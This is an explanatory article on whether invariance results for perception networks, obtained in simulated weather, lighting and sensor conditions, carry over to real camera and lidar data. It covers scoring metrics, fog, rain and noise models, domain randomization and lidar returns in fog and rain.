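# Whether invariance shown in simulation transfers to real sensor data

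## What does it mean for a simulated invariance result to transfer?

A perception network is the part of a self-driving car or robot that turns raw sensor data, such as camera images or the laser echoes of a lidar, into a description of the surroundings, including people, vehicles and the edge of the road. Developers test these networks in simulation as well as on real recordings, because a simulator can supply rain, fog or darkness on demand. But a deployed network works on real data, where a result from simulated images may not hold.

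A pedestrian detector, a network that draws a box around each person in a camera image, has to find the same people on a rainy night as on a dry one. Suppose its developer has plenty of real images from dry nights but none from rainy nights. The developer uses a simulator to render the same streets with and without rain, runs the detector on both sets of images, and finds almost no difference. This result transfers if the detector also works as well on real rainy nights as on real dry ones. It can fail to transfer even if the developer ran the test correctly.

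### The test and its terms

What the developer ran is an invariance test: a test that changes one attribute of the input that should not matter and checks that the output stays within a tolerance. The attribute is whatever the test varies, here rain, elsewhere fog, time of day or the texture of a surface. The tolerance is the largest change that the developer will accept. Sensitivity is the change in the network's score or output when the attribute changes. With $S$ for the score,

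$$\text{sensitivity} = S(\text{rain}) - S(\text{dry}),$$

and a value near zero means that the network is invariant to rain.

Invariance tests are a form of what software engineers call metamorphic testing, which Adigun (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, describes as checking relations between a program's inputs and outputs when the right output for a single input is hard to determine. For example, nobody can say exactly how far a driving network should turn the wheel in a given frame, but a change of weather that leaves the road passable should not change the answer much. *DeepRoad* (2018) used a generative network to repaint road scenes in different weather and counted thousands of inconsistent behaviors across three driving models. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) does something similar with a modern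 image generator, starting from frames of a driving simulator. A count like *DeepRoad*'s measures faults on generated images and does not establish how many of them real weather would cause.

A simulator can change one thing and hold the rest of the scene fixed, which is seldom possible on a real road. Traffic and pedestrians also change between dry and rainy recordings, so any difference in the detector's score mixes the effect of rain with the effects of those other changes. To isolate the effect of weather, Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, took five videos from KITTI, a set of driving recordings from the German city of Karlsruhe, and rebuilt each one in a game engine. They then rendered each scene again with different light, fog or rain while every car kept its path. They describe measuring the effect of weather with all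 else equal as "impractical or even impossible in real-world conditions".

### What the scores measure

For a detector, $S$ is usually average precision (AP), a number from 0 to 1 that combines missed objects and false detections. A detector assigns a confidence to every box it draws. If the developer keeps only the most confident boxes, nearly all of them will contain a person, but the detector will miss many people. Lowering the confidence threshold lets the detector find more people but also adds false detections, such as lampposts marked as people. AP is the average share of correct boxes across the whole range of this trade-off. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by a minimum amount, which varies between benchmarks.

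Networks that label every pixel as road, sky, person and so on are usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. Suppose the network marks 100 pixels as "person", the true person also covers 100 pixels, and 80 pixels are in both regions. Together the regions cover 120 pixels, so the score for that class is 80/120, or 0.67. The mIoU is the average of these scores over all classes and ranges from 0 to 1.

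Both numbers are summaries, so either can stay the same while its components change. In Gaidon and colleagues' simulated rain, the share of one tracker's detections that were correct rose by 1.2 percentage points, while the share of cars it found fell by 8.6 points. For a pedestrian detector, the second change is the more worrying one, so a developer who tests invariance only on AP should measure missed people separately.

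### Four things that can carry over

"Transfer" can refer to at least four findings. Between simulated and real data, a network may get the same score, several networks may rank in the same order, a network may be equally sensitive to the attribute, or each test case may get the same pass or fail verdict. The table gives invented AP scores for three pedestrian detectors, with a tolerance of 0.03.

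| Detector | Simulated, dry | Simulated, rain | Simulated sensitivity | Real, dry | Real, rain | Real sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.79 | −0.01 | 0.80 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.52 | −0.13 | 0.55 | 0.54 | −0.01 |

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a network's result on real data and its result on matching simulated data. On dry nights detector A has no gap at all, and a developer who compared only dry scores would call the simulator excellent. Yet the simulator is badly wrong about what rain does to A. Detector B is the opposite case. Its real scores fall 0.12 short of its simulated ones, and its sensitivity is still right, because the gap is the same size in both weathers. As for the order of the three, it is A, B, C in all four columns of scores. The ranking transfers perfectly while the simulated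 sensitivity is wrong for two detectors out of three. (Ranking can also fail alone: if B's real scores were 0.50 and 0.49, it would drop below C, and its sensitivity would still match.)

In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) distinguish a reality gap, which is how far the simulated environment departs from the real one, from a performance gap, which is how far the scores differ. The sim-to-real gap defined above is a performance gap. A simulator can render rain crudely and still give the right score if the crude details don't affect the network's output.

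Detector A has a published counterpart. In *Virtual KITTI 2*, Cabon, Murray and Humenberger (2020) rendered the same five streets with newer graphics and ran a car tracker on the old and new versions. Their main score, tracking accuracy, starts at 100% and subtracts for missed cars, false detections and confused identities. In clear weather, both versions reproduced the real result almost exactly, with 90.1% simulated and 90.1% real for the old version, and 91.2% and 91.5% for the new. Adding rain lowered the score by 29.8 points in the old version and 16.5 in the new. Morning light lowered it by 6.4 points in the old version and 0.9 in the new, so a developer with a tolerance of two points would have failed the tracker on morning light in the old rendering and passed it in the new.

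Cabon and colleagues warn that the drops in score are hard to compare because they implemented weather and light so differently in the two versions; the new rain may simply be lighter. The close match in clear weather is also partly a product of tuning, since they looked for tracker settings that made the real and simulated scores high and similar. Even allowing for both points, the clear-weather score is a poor guide to sensitivity to weather. The original recordings are mostly sunny, so they contain no real rain to show which rendering was closer.

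Most of the encouraging evidence from robotics concerns ranking. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) proposed judging a simulator by whether a method that beats another in simulation also beats it in reality. They scanned a laboratory and ran nine navigation models in both the real room and its scanned copy. When they ranked the models by a score that rewards short paths, nine of the 36 pairs were in opposite orders in simulation and reality. Some models had learned to slide along simulated walls, which real robots cannot do. Better simulator settings cut the reversals to five and raised the correlation between simulated and real success rates from 0.18 to 0.844, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. Recent simulators do better still. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), for example, reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between simulated and real results for robots that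 pick up objects, based on 752 real picking tasks.

The choice of measure matters even within ranking studies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes that linear correlation becomes unstable when the real success rates are close together, and that it doesn't directly measure whether the models are ranked correctly. Ranking studies help someone choose between models, but they don't support a claim about rain, for the reason shown in the table.

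### Which of them an invariance claim needs

The developer adds the simulated effect of rain to the real score on dry nights and treats the sum as the real score on rainy nights. For detector B this gives 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59, which is correct. For detector A it gives 0.79, but the real score is 0.68. Only the simulated difference between dry and rainy nights enters the sum, so only that difference has to be right. An invariance claim about average performance therefore requires the same sensitivity in simulation as in reality.

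Researchers who study human drivers in simulators make the same distinction under other names. According to *Beyond Basics*, a simulator has absolute validity when drivers behave the same in it as on the road, and relative validity when a factor has the same effect in both. If alcohol worsens driving in the same way in both, the simulator is good enough for studying alcohol's effect on driving, even if everyone drives a little faster in it. *Guiding Framework for Driver Assessment Using Driving Simulators* says that absolute validity may be hard to obtain, but that relative validity is enough for many applications.

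A network's sensitivity to a change in simulation can match its sensitivity to the same change in reality. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) tested networks that steer a robot arm from camera images. They mainly wanted the simulator to rank the networks correctly, and they say they did not seek a one-to-one copy of real behavior. But they also measured how changing the table's appearance affected success. New patterned textures reduced success by 24% in simulation and 25% in reality, while new plain colors reduced it by 2% and 4%. An invariance claim requires this kind of result, but this one comes from two versions of one arm-control network and is little evidence about tasks such as detecting pedestrians in the rain.

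Sometimes the claim is not just about an average but about *every* scene of a given kind, such as that rain never changes the detector's answer. The simulated and real verdicts then have to match scene by scene. Imagine 100 streets, each with a dry and a rainy version. The detector fails on five streets in simulation and on five different streets in reality. The failure rates match and the verdicts agree on 90 of the 100 streets, but the simulation has found none of the real failures. *X2Real* (2026) contains a small example from robotics. A robot arm tasked with putting a spoon into a bowl succeeded in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, "but in different ways".

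Having matching verdicts is in one respect a weaker requirement than having matching sensitivity. With a tolerance of 0.05, a simulated drop of 0.01 and a real drop of 0.04 both pass, and the difference doesn't matter to a developer who needs only the pass.

### Two ways to be wrong

The simulated sensitivity can be wrong in either direction. In a missed sensitivity, the simulation shows invariance but the network is sensitive on real data, as with detector A. In a false alarm, the simulation shows a sensitivity that does not appear on real data, as with detector C.

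A missed sensitivity threatens safety because the developer stops testing for it. The developer records a pass for rain, spends the test budget on something else, and ships a detector that overlooks people on wet nights. The problem doesn't show up in the simulated results, so the first evidence of it may come from the road. A false alarm at least leads engineers to investigate C. They perhaps retrain it or pay for a test in real rain, and discover that the fault lay in the simulated rain. By then they have lost time and money, and may have discarded a sound network.

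Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for whole driving systems in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, and call a pass in simulation that becomes a failure in reality "false confidence". They ask researchers to publish the full table of agreements and disagreements between simulated and real verdicts, since a single agreement rate doesn't show which error occurred. They also note that a stricter criterion, such as a tighter tolerance, can be the right choice where false confidence is the worse error, but that it produces more false alarms, which researchers should report too. But tightening has a limit. Detector A's simulated drop was 0.01, and any tolerance small enough to catch it would also have failed B.

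Invariance is also separate from quality. In real rain A scores 0.68 and C scores 0.54, so a buyer who wants the best detector for wet nights should choose A, even though it is sensitive to rain. But the buyer can't assume that A's dry score of 0.80 holds in rain.

### Testing on simulated data is not training on it

Most of the literature on simulated data is about training networks on simulated images so that they perform better on real ones. In 2016, Gaidon and colleagues observed that this was common practice and that they knew of no systematic study of the reverse, training on real data and testing on simulated data. Kadian and colleagues and Li and colleagues both explain that their question is about testing.

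Training and testing make different demands on the simulator. Simulated training data can be unrealistic and still be useful, because a later test on real data shows whether the network improved. Domain randomization relies on this by drawing simulator settings such as texture, light and noise at random from wide ranges. A network trained on enough unrealistic variants may handle real data as another variant, and Aljalbout and colleagues describe the method as one of the most widely used ways to train a robot that copes with the real world. When the test itself is simulated, there is no later check on real data, so unrealistic rain directly corrupts the evidence.

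A simulation's success in testing is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed in training, and vice versa. When used as a clear-weather test, the newer rendering by Cabon and colleagues gave a score within 0.3 points of the real one. But a tracker whose detector was trained on the five rendered videos scored 71.5% on other real videos, compared with 83.9% when the detector was trained on the five real originals. The arm experiments of Li and colleagues suggest the same about randomization. Their simulated results for six networks had a correlation of 0.778 with real success rates when averaged over heavily randomized scenes, and 0.924 when they matched the simulated scene to photographs of the real one.

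## How do simulators vary weather, light and texture in camera images?

To match a photograph of a real scene, as Li and colleagues set out to do, a simulator has to reproduce every step between the scene and the stored image. Light leaves the sun or a lamp, bounces off surfaces, crosses the air, passes through a lens and lands on a sensor, and the camera then processes the sensor's output. An attribute such as rain affects several of these steps. If the simulator leaves one of them out, the images lack that part of the rain's effect, and the network may pass the test only for that reason.

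### From the street to the stored image

In *Using Simulation to Quantify the Performance of Automotive Perception Systems*, Liu, Shah and colleagues (2023) modeled the whole chain for car cameras, starting with geometry and materials. Each road, tree and car is a mesh, a surface built from small flat pieces, with settings that describe its material, such as metal, glass or cloth. Texture is easy to vary because the simulator can keep the mesh and swap the pattern or material that covers it. But simulated surfaces often lack the texture and reflectance of real ones, and Aljalbout and colleagues list low-resolution objects and generic materials among the reasons.

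The simulator next calculates how much light reaches the camera from each point of the scene, a step called light transport. Liu and colleagues use ray tracing, which follows individual paths of light between lamps, surfaces and camera. Because light from different sources adds up, a simulator can also render each group of sources separately and mix the results afterwards. *ISETHDR* (2024) stores 2,000 driving scenes in this form, with four maps of light per scene, so the same street can appear under different lighting with every car and pedestrian in the same place, as an invariance test requires. However, engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of companies that test driving systems, named lighting and shadows among the things that are costly or difficult to simulate faithfully.

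A real lens bends straight lines near the edge of the image, spreads each point of light into a small spot, and scatters light from bright lamps across the picture (flare). Many fast simulators use an ideal pinhole camera, which has none of these effects. According to *SOLAS* (2025), a survey found that automotive simulators lack a realistic optical lens. *SOLAS* adds one by blurring the image with point spread functions, which describe how the lens spreads a single point of light.

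A simulator can vary the exposure time (how long the sensor collects light), pixel size and noise, but simple simulators omit motion blur, saturation (when a pixel cannot get any brighter) and the skewed shapes that appear when a sensor reads its rows one after another. *VisionSIM* (Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) renders a clean scene first and applies the sensor's imperfections afterwards, so it can run one rendered sequence through many sensor models or vary the noise alone.

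Finally, the camera turns raw sensor values into a color image. Each pixel measures only red, green or blue, so the camera estimates the other two from neighboring pixels (demosaicking). It also adjusts brightness and white balance, the relative strength of the three colors. Standard rendering engines produce a finished color image directly, without these steps.

In *Camera simulation for robot simulation*, Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022) changed one part of a simulated camera at a time and checked whether a network's simulated performance moved closer to its real performance. They tested one network that detects traffic cones in a laboratory and another that labels the pixels in images of city streets. For the cone detector, replacing the calibrated lens with a pinhole made the simulation much less realistic. On the city images, matching the real camera's color balance helped more than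 any other change to the camera. Noise had less effect than color or lens distortion, even at about five times the level in the real images. The largest improvement in both cases came from using a network to repaint the whole simulated image to look real, so they conclude that effort should go first into the scene's appearance and large-scale effects such as color.

However, that ranking concerns the sim-to-real gap, not sensitivity. The images also contained very little noise. Night images contain far more, so a step that was negligible in the laboratory can determine the test result at night.

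### Fog

Fog has the simplest model of any weather. Its droplets remove part of the light coming from an object, and they scatter light from the sky into the camera. For each pixel,

$$\text{observed brightness} = J\,t + L\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}.$$

$J$ is the pixel's brightness in clear weather, $L$ is the brightness of the fog itself, and $t$ is the share of the object's light that gets through. $t$ falls with the distance $d$, and falls faster in denser fog, which has a larger $\beta$. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which $t$ has fallen to 0.05, which is about $3/\beta$. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) used the model to add fog to photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of labeled street scenes.

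With a visibility of 100 m, $\beta$ is about 0.03 per meter, and at 50 m $t = e^{-1.5}$, or 0.22. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat stands 50 m away in front of a wall. On a scale from 0 to 1, the coat has a brightness of 0.1, the wall 0.4 and the fog 0.8. In the foggy image, the coat has a brightness of 0.64 and the wall 0.71. The difference between them falls from 0.30 to 0.07 because it is multiplied by $t$, whatever the brightness of the fog. At 100 m the difference would be 0.015, or about four of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image.

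The developer sets $\beta$ but needs a source for $L$ and $d$. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, measured $L$ in more than 2,000 real daytime fog images. It averaged about 0.64 in one dataset and 0.85 in another, with nearly equal values for red, green and blue. Sampling $L$ from the blue sky of a clear photograph turns the fog blue, so they make $L$ gray and keep it within the measured range.

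Distance is harder. A rendered scene comes with exact distances, so *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) adds fog only to such scenes. For a photograph, a program has to estimate the distances, and poor estimates leave holes and sudden jumps in the fog (*SynFog*, 2024). Mohamed and Huang tried filling the gaps between lidar measurements, but this could place the sky 40 to 50 m away, which left the most distant part of the picture too clear. They switched to a network that estimates distance from the photograph alone. It handles the sky properly, but its average error on nearer objects is 15%, compared with 5% for the lidar method. At 50 m in the fog described above, a 15% error puts $t$ anywhere from 0.18 to 0.28.

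Even with perfect distances, the usual version of the model assumes the same density and the same $L$ everywhere. Real fog drifts in banks, and at night it glows around headlights and street lamps. (It also weakens and scatters lidar pulses, which need a model of their own.)

### Rain

Rain affects an image in several ways, and most simulators reproduce only some of them. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, add falling rain to real photographs in two layers. One layer consists of drops too small or too far away to fill a pixel, which together act like thin fog. For the camera used in KITTI, they calculate that this layer contains about 99% of drops in heavy rain of 50 mm per hour. Their formula gives such rain a $\beta$ of about 0.0043 per meter, a seventh of the value in the fog example, so about 80% of the light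 from a pedestrian 50 m away still reaches the camera.

The remaining drops appear as streaks. A physics program calculates where each drop falls. Because the drop moves while the shutter is open, it blurs into a line whose length depends on the camera as well as the weather. Each drop also gathers light from a field of about 165 degrees, much wider than the photograph, so the program has to estimate what lies outside the frame. Finally, Tremblay and colleagues restore the average brightness of the original image, because a real camera would compensate for the darker sky by changing its exposure.

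This method leaves out clouds, wet surfaces, and water drops on the lens or windshield. A wet road reflects headlights and traffic lights, and can show an upside-down image of a car. Drops blur and distort whole patches of the image and can stay in place for many frames. Other programs simulate drops by tracing light through them on a virtual pane of glass.

Streaks may well be the least important of these effects. Tremblay and colleagues also examined real rain in nuScenes, a large set of driving recordings, and describe dark, gloomy images with out-of-focus drops on the lens and no visible falling rain. A developer who tests a detector for that camera by adding streaks to dry photographs is varying something the camera hardly records and leaving out the darkness and lens drops, so the test can easily miss the detector's sensitivity to them.

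### Night and sensor noise

Night scenes combine very little light with a few very bright lamps. Liu and colleagues simulated 13 cameras looking at the same cars on the same rural roads by day and by night, and measured how well a standard detector found the cars. Detection was much worse at night with every camera, and the drop was larger than the differences between cameras. Because only the lighting changed, the drop measures sensitivity to lighting in simulation.

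The measured sensitivity to light also depends on the camera's exposure rule, and a different rule would have given a different result with the same detector. The simulated cameras chose an exposure that brought the brightest spot in the middle of the image to 90% of the sensor's maximum, up to a limit of 16 milliseconds. In some scenes with distant cars, this rule saturated the images, which made detection worse. The sensor's design matters too. *ISETHDR* includes a view from inside a tunnel in which a single reading of the sensor saturates at the bright opening, while a combination of several readings keeps the contrast across the whole scene.

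Liu and colleagues did not simulate motion, and they say that flare is important but hard to model. At 50 km/h, a car travels 22 cm during a 16-millisecond exposure, enough to blur nearby objects. Simulated night images without blur or flare are probably easier to interpret than real ones.

Darkness also makes noise more visible. The standard model, as *FBI-Denoiser* (2021) presents it, gives the noise in each pixel a variance with two parts:

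$$\text{variance} = a \cdot \text{signal} + b.$$

The first part comes from the random arrival of photons. A pixel that should collect 100 photons will sometimes collect 90 or 110, and the variance of such counts equals their average. The factor $a$ converts counts into the camera's units. The second part, $b$, comes mostly from the electronics that read the sensor and is present even in complete darkness. *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising* (2021) therefore takes this part from real images shot with all light blocked, without using a formula. *DiffPhysCam* (2025) also includes a current that flows in the sensor even without light. Its effect builds up during the exposure, so it matters more in the long exposures used at night.

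The formula shows why darkening a daytime photograph does not produce a night photograph. Take a sensor with $a = 1$ and $b = 25$, measured in electrons. By day a pixel collects 10,000 electrons, with a typical error of 100, or 1%. At night it collects 100 electrons with a variance of 125, so the typical error is about 11 electrons, or 11%. If a filter divides the daytime image by 100, it divides the noise by 100 as well. The pixel then has the right brightness for night, but its error is still 1% rather than 11%. To correct for this, *Rawgment* (2022) accounts for the noise already in the raw images it alters and adds only what is missing.

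The two-part formula applies to raw sensor values. According to *Practical Noise Simulation for RGB Images* (2022), the noise distribution changes significantly when a camera converts raw values into a finished color image. Most perception networks take finished images as input, so a simulator should add noise to the raw values before processing them as the camera would.

### Four ways to make the variation

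The easiest way is to lay a filter over a real photograph. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, did this with seven effects: fog, rain, snow, darkness, brightness, flare and shadow. They increased each effect until the detector first failed. On average, Faster R-CNN first failed at 71.9% of the maximum intensity, and versions of the YOLO detector at about 43%. The buildings, people and camera are real and stay where they were. But the percentages refer to the filter's own scale, so they can't be read as millimeters of rain per hour. Tremblay and colleagues also add rain with a kind of filter, but theirs has a physical scale. Neither filter can easily remove the sun's shadows from a daytime street or give a truck a new paint pattern.

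CARLA and AirSim, two widely used driving and drone simulators, run on a commercial game engine. A developer can change the weather, the lamps or a material while the program tracks every object's exact position. The simulators are also fast enough for a simulated car to react to its camera images. But everything in those images is artificial, and how an engine implements weather can decide the outcome, as with the two renderings of rain that Cabon and colleagues compared.

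Physically based camera simulation, the approach of Liu and colleagues, offers the control of a game engine and also models the lens, sensor and image processing. *SynFog* applies it to weather by rendering each scene once in clear air and three times in fog, with visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 m, and can also output raw sensor data. This approach is in principle the soundest of the four for testing invariance to rain, fog or darkness, because each change is specified in physical units and applied at the right step of image formation. However, it is slow and requires detailed measurements of the deployed camera. Even a perfect lens model also can't correct flaws in the scene itself, such as trees that look like plastic.

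Learned methods take the appearance of the scene from real recordings. Some reconstruct a street from a recorded drive. In Gaussian splatting, the most common recent technique, a program fills the scene with a huge number of soft colored blobs and adjusts them until the rendered views match the recorded ones. *SimULi* (2025) does this for camera and lidar together and works with arbitrary camera models. *SaLF* (2025) uses small local fields instead of blobs. *Cam2Sim* (2026) runs the simulation in CARLA and takes the camera images from a reconstruction. A later section covers whether detectors react to such scenes as they do to real ones.

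Reconstruction suits changes of viewpoint or traffic better than changes of weather. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as blobs that store the colors the camera recorded, including shadows and the look of dry asphalt. To add rain, the program would have to separate the road's material from the light that fell on it. *In the Driver's Seat* mentions materials and reflections as remaining difficulties of Gaussian splatting, and a wet street at night has many reflections.

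The other group generates new images. A diffusion editor adds random noise to a photograph and then removes it in many small steps, guided by a request such as "the same street in heavy rain". Adding more noise lets the editor change the picture more. A driving world model is a network trained on driving video to predict how a scene continues. Some of these models also accept a description of the weather. Unlike a streak filter, both methods can produce clouds, puddles and dim light together.

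But a learned image editor may change more than the developer asked for. Tremblay and colleagues trained an image-to-image network on dry and rainy recordings and used it to make dry streets look wet. The network offered no way to set the amount of rain, and in one image it drew the reflection of a pole that did not exist. It also blurred entire images, because drops on the lens had blurred many of the rainy training images and the network could not separate this blur from the rest of the scene. If a detector's score falls on such images, the developer can't tell whether rain or blur caused it. An editor can also smudge out a distant pedestrian, so that the detector is scored as missing a person and falsely appears sensitive to the change in weather. Or it can redraw a half-hidden pedestrian more clearly, which can hide a real sensitivity.

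That network is from 2020, and current generators make much cleaner images, but the cause of the problem remains. Training rewards an image-editing model for producing plausible rainy streets, and a street with one fewer parked car looks just as plausible. People don't reliably catch such errors either. In Tremblay and colleagues' survey, viewers rated the realism of the network's rain at 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, despite its impossible reflections, compared with 0.44 for the physical simulation and 0.77 for real photographs.

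A developer can partly test for this problem by using the image editor to turn a dry street into a dry street. Any change in the detector's output then comes from the editing itself. This control misses changes that the editor makes only when it adds rain, so someone also has to check that each labeled person and vehicle is still in the same place and at the same size.

### Domain randomization

The methods described so far try to produce one accurate version of the rain. Domain randomization instead uses many versions, most of them inaccurate. An early paper on it, cited by Elmquist and colleagues, is *Domain randomization for transferring deep neural networks from simulation to the real world* (Tobin, Fong and others, 2017).

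The developer first lists the simulator's settings, such as the texture of each surface, the number and position of the lamps, the camera angle and the noise level, and gives each one a range, usually much wider than is realistic. For every training image, the program picks a random value for each setting and renders the scene, which might show a pink road under green light. The labels stay correct because the program records where it placed each object. After many thousands of images, the network cannot rely on the color of the road or the direction of the light, because these keep changing. It has to use whatever stays the same, such as the shape of a person, which also appears in real photographs.

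The same machinery can generate tests. To test invariance to rain, the program draws the street, textures and light at random, renders the scene with and without rain while keeping all other settings identical, and compares the network's outputs. Repeating this with many random scenes guards against a lucky result on one street. If a network passes on all of 1,000 independently drawn pairs, its failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

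That figure holds only for pairs drawn by the same program from the same ranges. Random draws cover only the effects for which the simulator has a setting. If it cannot put drops on the lens, then neither 1,000 draws nor a million will contain one, and the 0.3% says nothing about them. The argument that reality is one more variation fails at the same point, because a real image with drops on the lens lies outside every range, however wide. Elmquist and colleagues object to randomization on similar grounds: it leaves the network to cope with the simulator's inaccuracies, and the simulator becomes less useful for predicting how a given network will behave in rare situations. (A network trained on the same random draws raises a further problem, because it has already practiced for the test.)

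Even when a simulator has every setting it needs, some combinations are very unlikely to come up. A real rainy night combines darkness, headlights, a wet road, a gray sky and a long exposure. If a program draws these five settings independently, and each has a one-in-ten chance of falling in the right range, it will produce that night about once in 100,000 draws. The developer has to link the settings deliberately, which requires knowing how they occur together in real weather.

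## How are lidar returns in bad weather simulated, and how well do they match real ones?

Unlike a camera, which only records incoming light, a lidar sends out its own light and times the reflection. Fog weakens that light on the way to the object and again on the way back, and also reflects some of it before it reaches the object. A simulator has to reproduce both effects. Mohamed and Huang could use a well-established fog formula for camera images, but they found no comparable standard for lidar.

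### From a pulse to a point

A lidar fires a short pulse of infrared laser light and measures how long the reflection takes to arrive. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a reflection that arrives after 333 nanoseconds has traveled 100 m, and the object is 50 m away. The distance and the direction of the beam give one point in space. The Velodyne HDL-64E, a common sensor on research cars, has 64 lasers that spin about ten times a second, and each turn yields a set of about 110,000 points, called a point cloud. Many lidars also store each point's intensity, the strength of the reflection.

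Simulators imitate the pulse by ray casting. They trace a straight line from each laser until it meets a surface, and place a point there. The surfaces can come from an artist's models or from real scans. For *LiDARsim*, Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues (2020) merged scans from about three drives along each street, removed the moving traffic and represented the remaining surfaces with small discs. They built a library of more than 25,000 vehicles and other moving objects in a similar way.

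Ray casting alone produces a point wherever a beam meets a surface. The real scans in *LiDARsim* had about 10% fewer points than the ray-cast ones, because a real sensor reports a return only if it is strong enough to stand out from the background. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, use a standard model of that strength. With the usual factor for slanted surfaces, the power that returns from a matt surface wider than the beam is

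$$P = C\,\frac{\rho\cos\theta}{R^{2}}\,e^{-2\alpha R}.$$

$C$ represents the sensor's properties, such as its laser power. $\rho$ is the surface's reflectivity, $\theta$ is the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface, and $R$ is the distance. The last factor accounts for the loss in the air and is close to 1 when the air is clear. Its $\alpha$ corresponds to $\beta$ in the camera fog model.

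A white van that reflects 80% of the light returns eight times as much power as a dark coat that reflects 10%. The angle matters most for the road. A beam from a sensor 2 m above the ground meets the asphalt 50 m away at a shallow angle, where $\cos\theta$ is only 0.04, so distant road is among the first things to disappear from a scan.

A simulator can calculate $P$ for every ray and delete the points that fall below a threshold, but this requires knowing the reflectivity of every surface. *LiDARsim* instead uses a network trained on pairs of ray-cast and real scans. The network uses the distance, angle and recorded intensity to estimate how likely each beam is to be lost, and the simulator deletes points at random with those probabilities. Manivasagam and colleagues compared this with simpler methods by training vehicle detectors on the simulated scans and testing them on real ones. Which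 points are missing apparently matters more than how many, since the detectors reached an AP of 0.692 when the training scans had no lost returns, 0.694 when the simulator removed a random 10% of points, and 0.716 with the learned losses.

Real returns also differ from simple ray casting in other ways. Each measured distance has a small random error, which a simulator can add as noise. A single pulse can produce several echoes, for example from a window and the seat behind it. Metal or water can deflect a pulse onto a second surface, so the sensor reports a point where there is no object.

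### Fog weakens returns and adds false ones

Take the fog from the camera example, with a visibility of 100 m and an $\alpha$ of about 0.03 per meter. The two-way loss for the pedestrian 50 m away is then

$$e^{-2 \times 0.03 \times 50} = e^{-3} \approx 0.05,$$

so only about 5% of the clear-air power comes back, compared with 22% of the light for the camera. The lidar's share is the square of the camera's, because its light makes the journey twice.

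Whether 5% is enough depends on how far the return in clear air exceeds the detection threshold. For a lidar that can just detect a dark coat with 10% reflectivity at 250 m in clear air, the return from the coat in this fog is about twice the threshold at 45 m, equal to it at about 52 m, and less than half of it at 60 m. The lidar points on the pedestrian therefore disappear over a few meters of added distance, while the pedestrian's image in a camera fades gradually.

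Fog droplets also reflect light back to the sensor. The nearest fog returns the most because the light travels the shortest distance, except in a small blind zone directly in front of the sensor, where the beam has not yet entered the receiver's field of view. This produces a broad peak in received power within the first few meters. Hahner and colleagues calculate this peak, add the weakened return from the solid object, and take the stronger of the two as the measured point.

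The detection threshold then determines whether a lost point disappears or moves. Suppose a wall 50 m away returns 100 units of power in clear air, the fog's own return peaks at 3 units, and the sensor detects anything above 2. In fog the wall returns 5 units, so its point stays in place with a lower intensity. A wall 70 m away would return 51 units in clear air but only 0.8 in fog. The strongest return would then come from the fog, and the sensor would report a false obstacle a few meters in front of the car. With a threshold of 4 units, it would report nothing in that direction.

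A simulator can therefore have the right fog density and still produce the wrong kind of error. Developers may also be unable to look up the necessary settings. Manufacturers generally do not publish the details of a sensor's optics, so Hahner and colleagues had to approximate part of them. Some sensors report the last return of each pulse as well as the strongest. The last returns contain fewer false points, but Hahner and colleagues still found a significant number on the Velodyne sensor.

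False points in fog are spread unevenly around the car. In one real scene that Hahner and colleagues show, the road has a hill on one side and open land on the other. The false points appear only on the open side, because the hill is close enough to return more light than the fog. Their simulation reproduces this half circle of points in a similar scene, while an older method designed to match measurements in a 30 m fog chamber does not. The comparison was made by eye on a few scenes, but it supports calculating false returns from the scene rather than scattering them at random.

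How much light fog removes and reflects also depends on droplet size, which a single visibility figure does not capture. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) replaced the usual visibility formula with calculations from droplet sizes. In strong advection fog, which forms when moist air drifts over a cold surface, the accuracy of a simulated car detector fell by about 10%. In moderate fog, the two methods gave comparable results. Both methods are simulations, so the comparison shows that the choice of method matters in dense fog, but not which method is closer to reality.

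### Rain, snow and spray

*Performance of Mobile LiDAR in Real Road Driving Conditions* says lidar gets worse in rain because drops intercept some pulses, so fewer points come from the object, and because some pulses return from a drop instead of the object, which gives a false distance. Both effects also occur in fog, but in different proportions. An average raindrop is about 1 mm wide, compared with 0.01 mm for a fog droplet, and there are far fewer raindrops than fog droplets. In heavy rain of 50 mm per hour, the loss is 0.0043 per meter, as given in the previous section. The two-way factor at 50 m is then $e^{-0.43}$, or 65%, compared with 5% in the fog.

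Rain is too sparse to treat as a uniform medium near the sensor, where a single drop can fill much of the laser beam. In *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect*, Haider, Pigniczki and colleagues (2023) therefore generate each drop individually. Their program draws a diameter for each drop, calculates how it falls and checks whether a beam hits it. It then simulates the arriving photons, the photodetector, the amplifier and the search for a peak in the signal.

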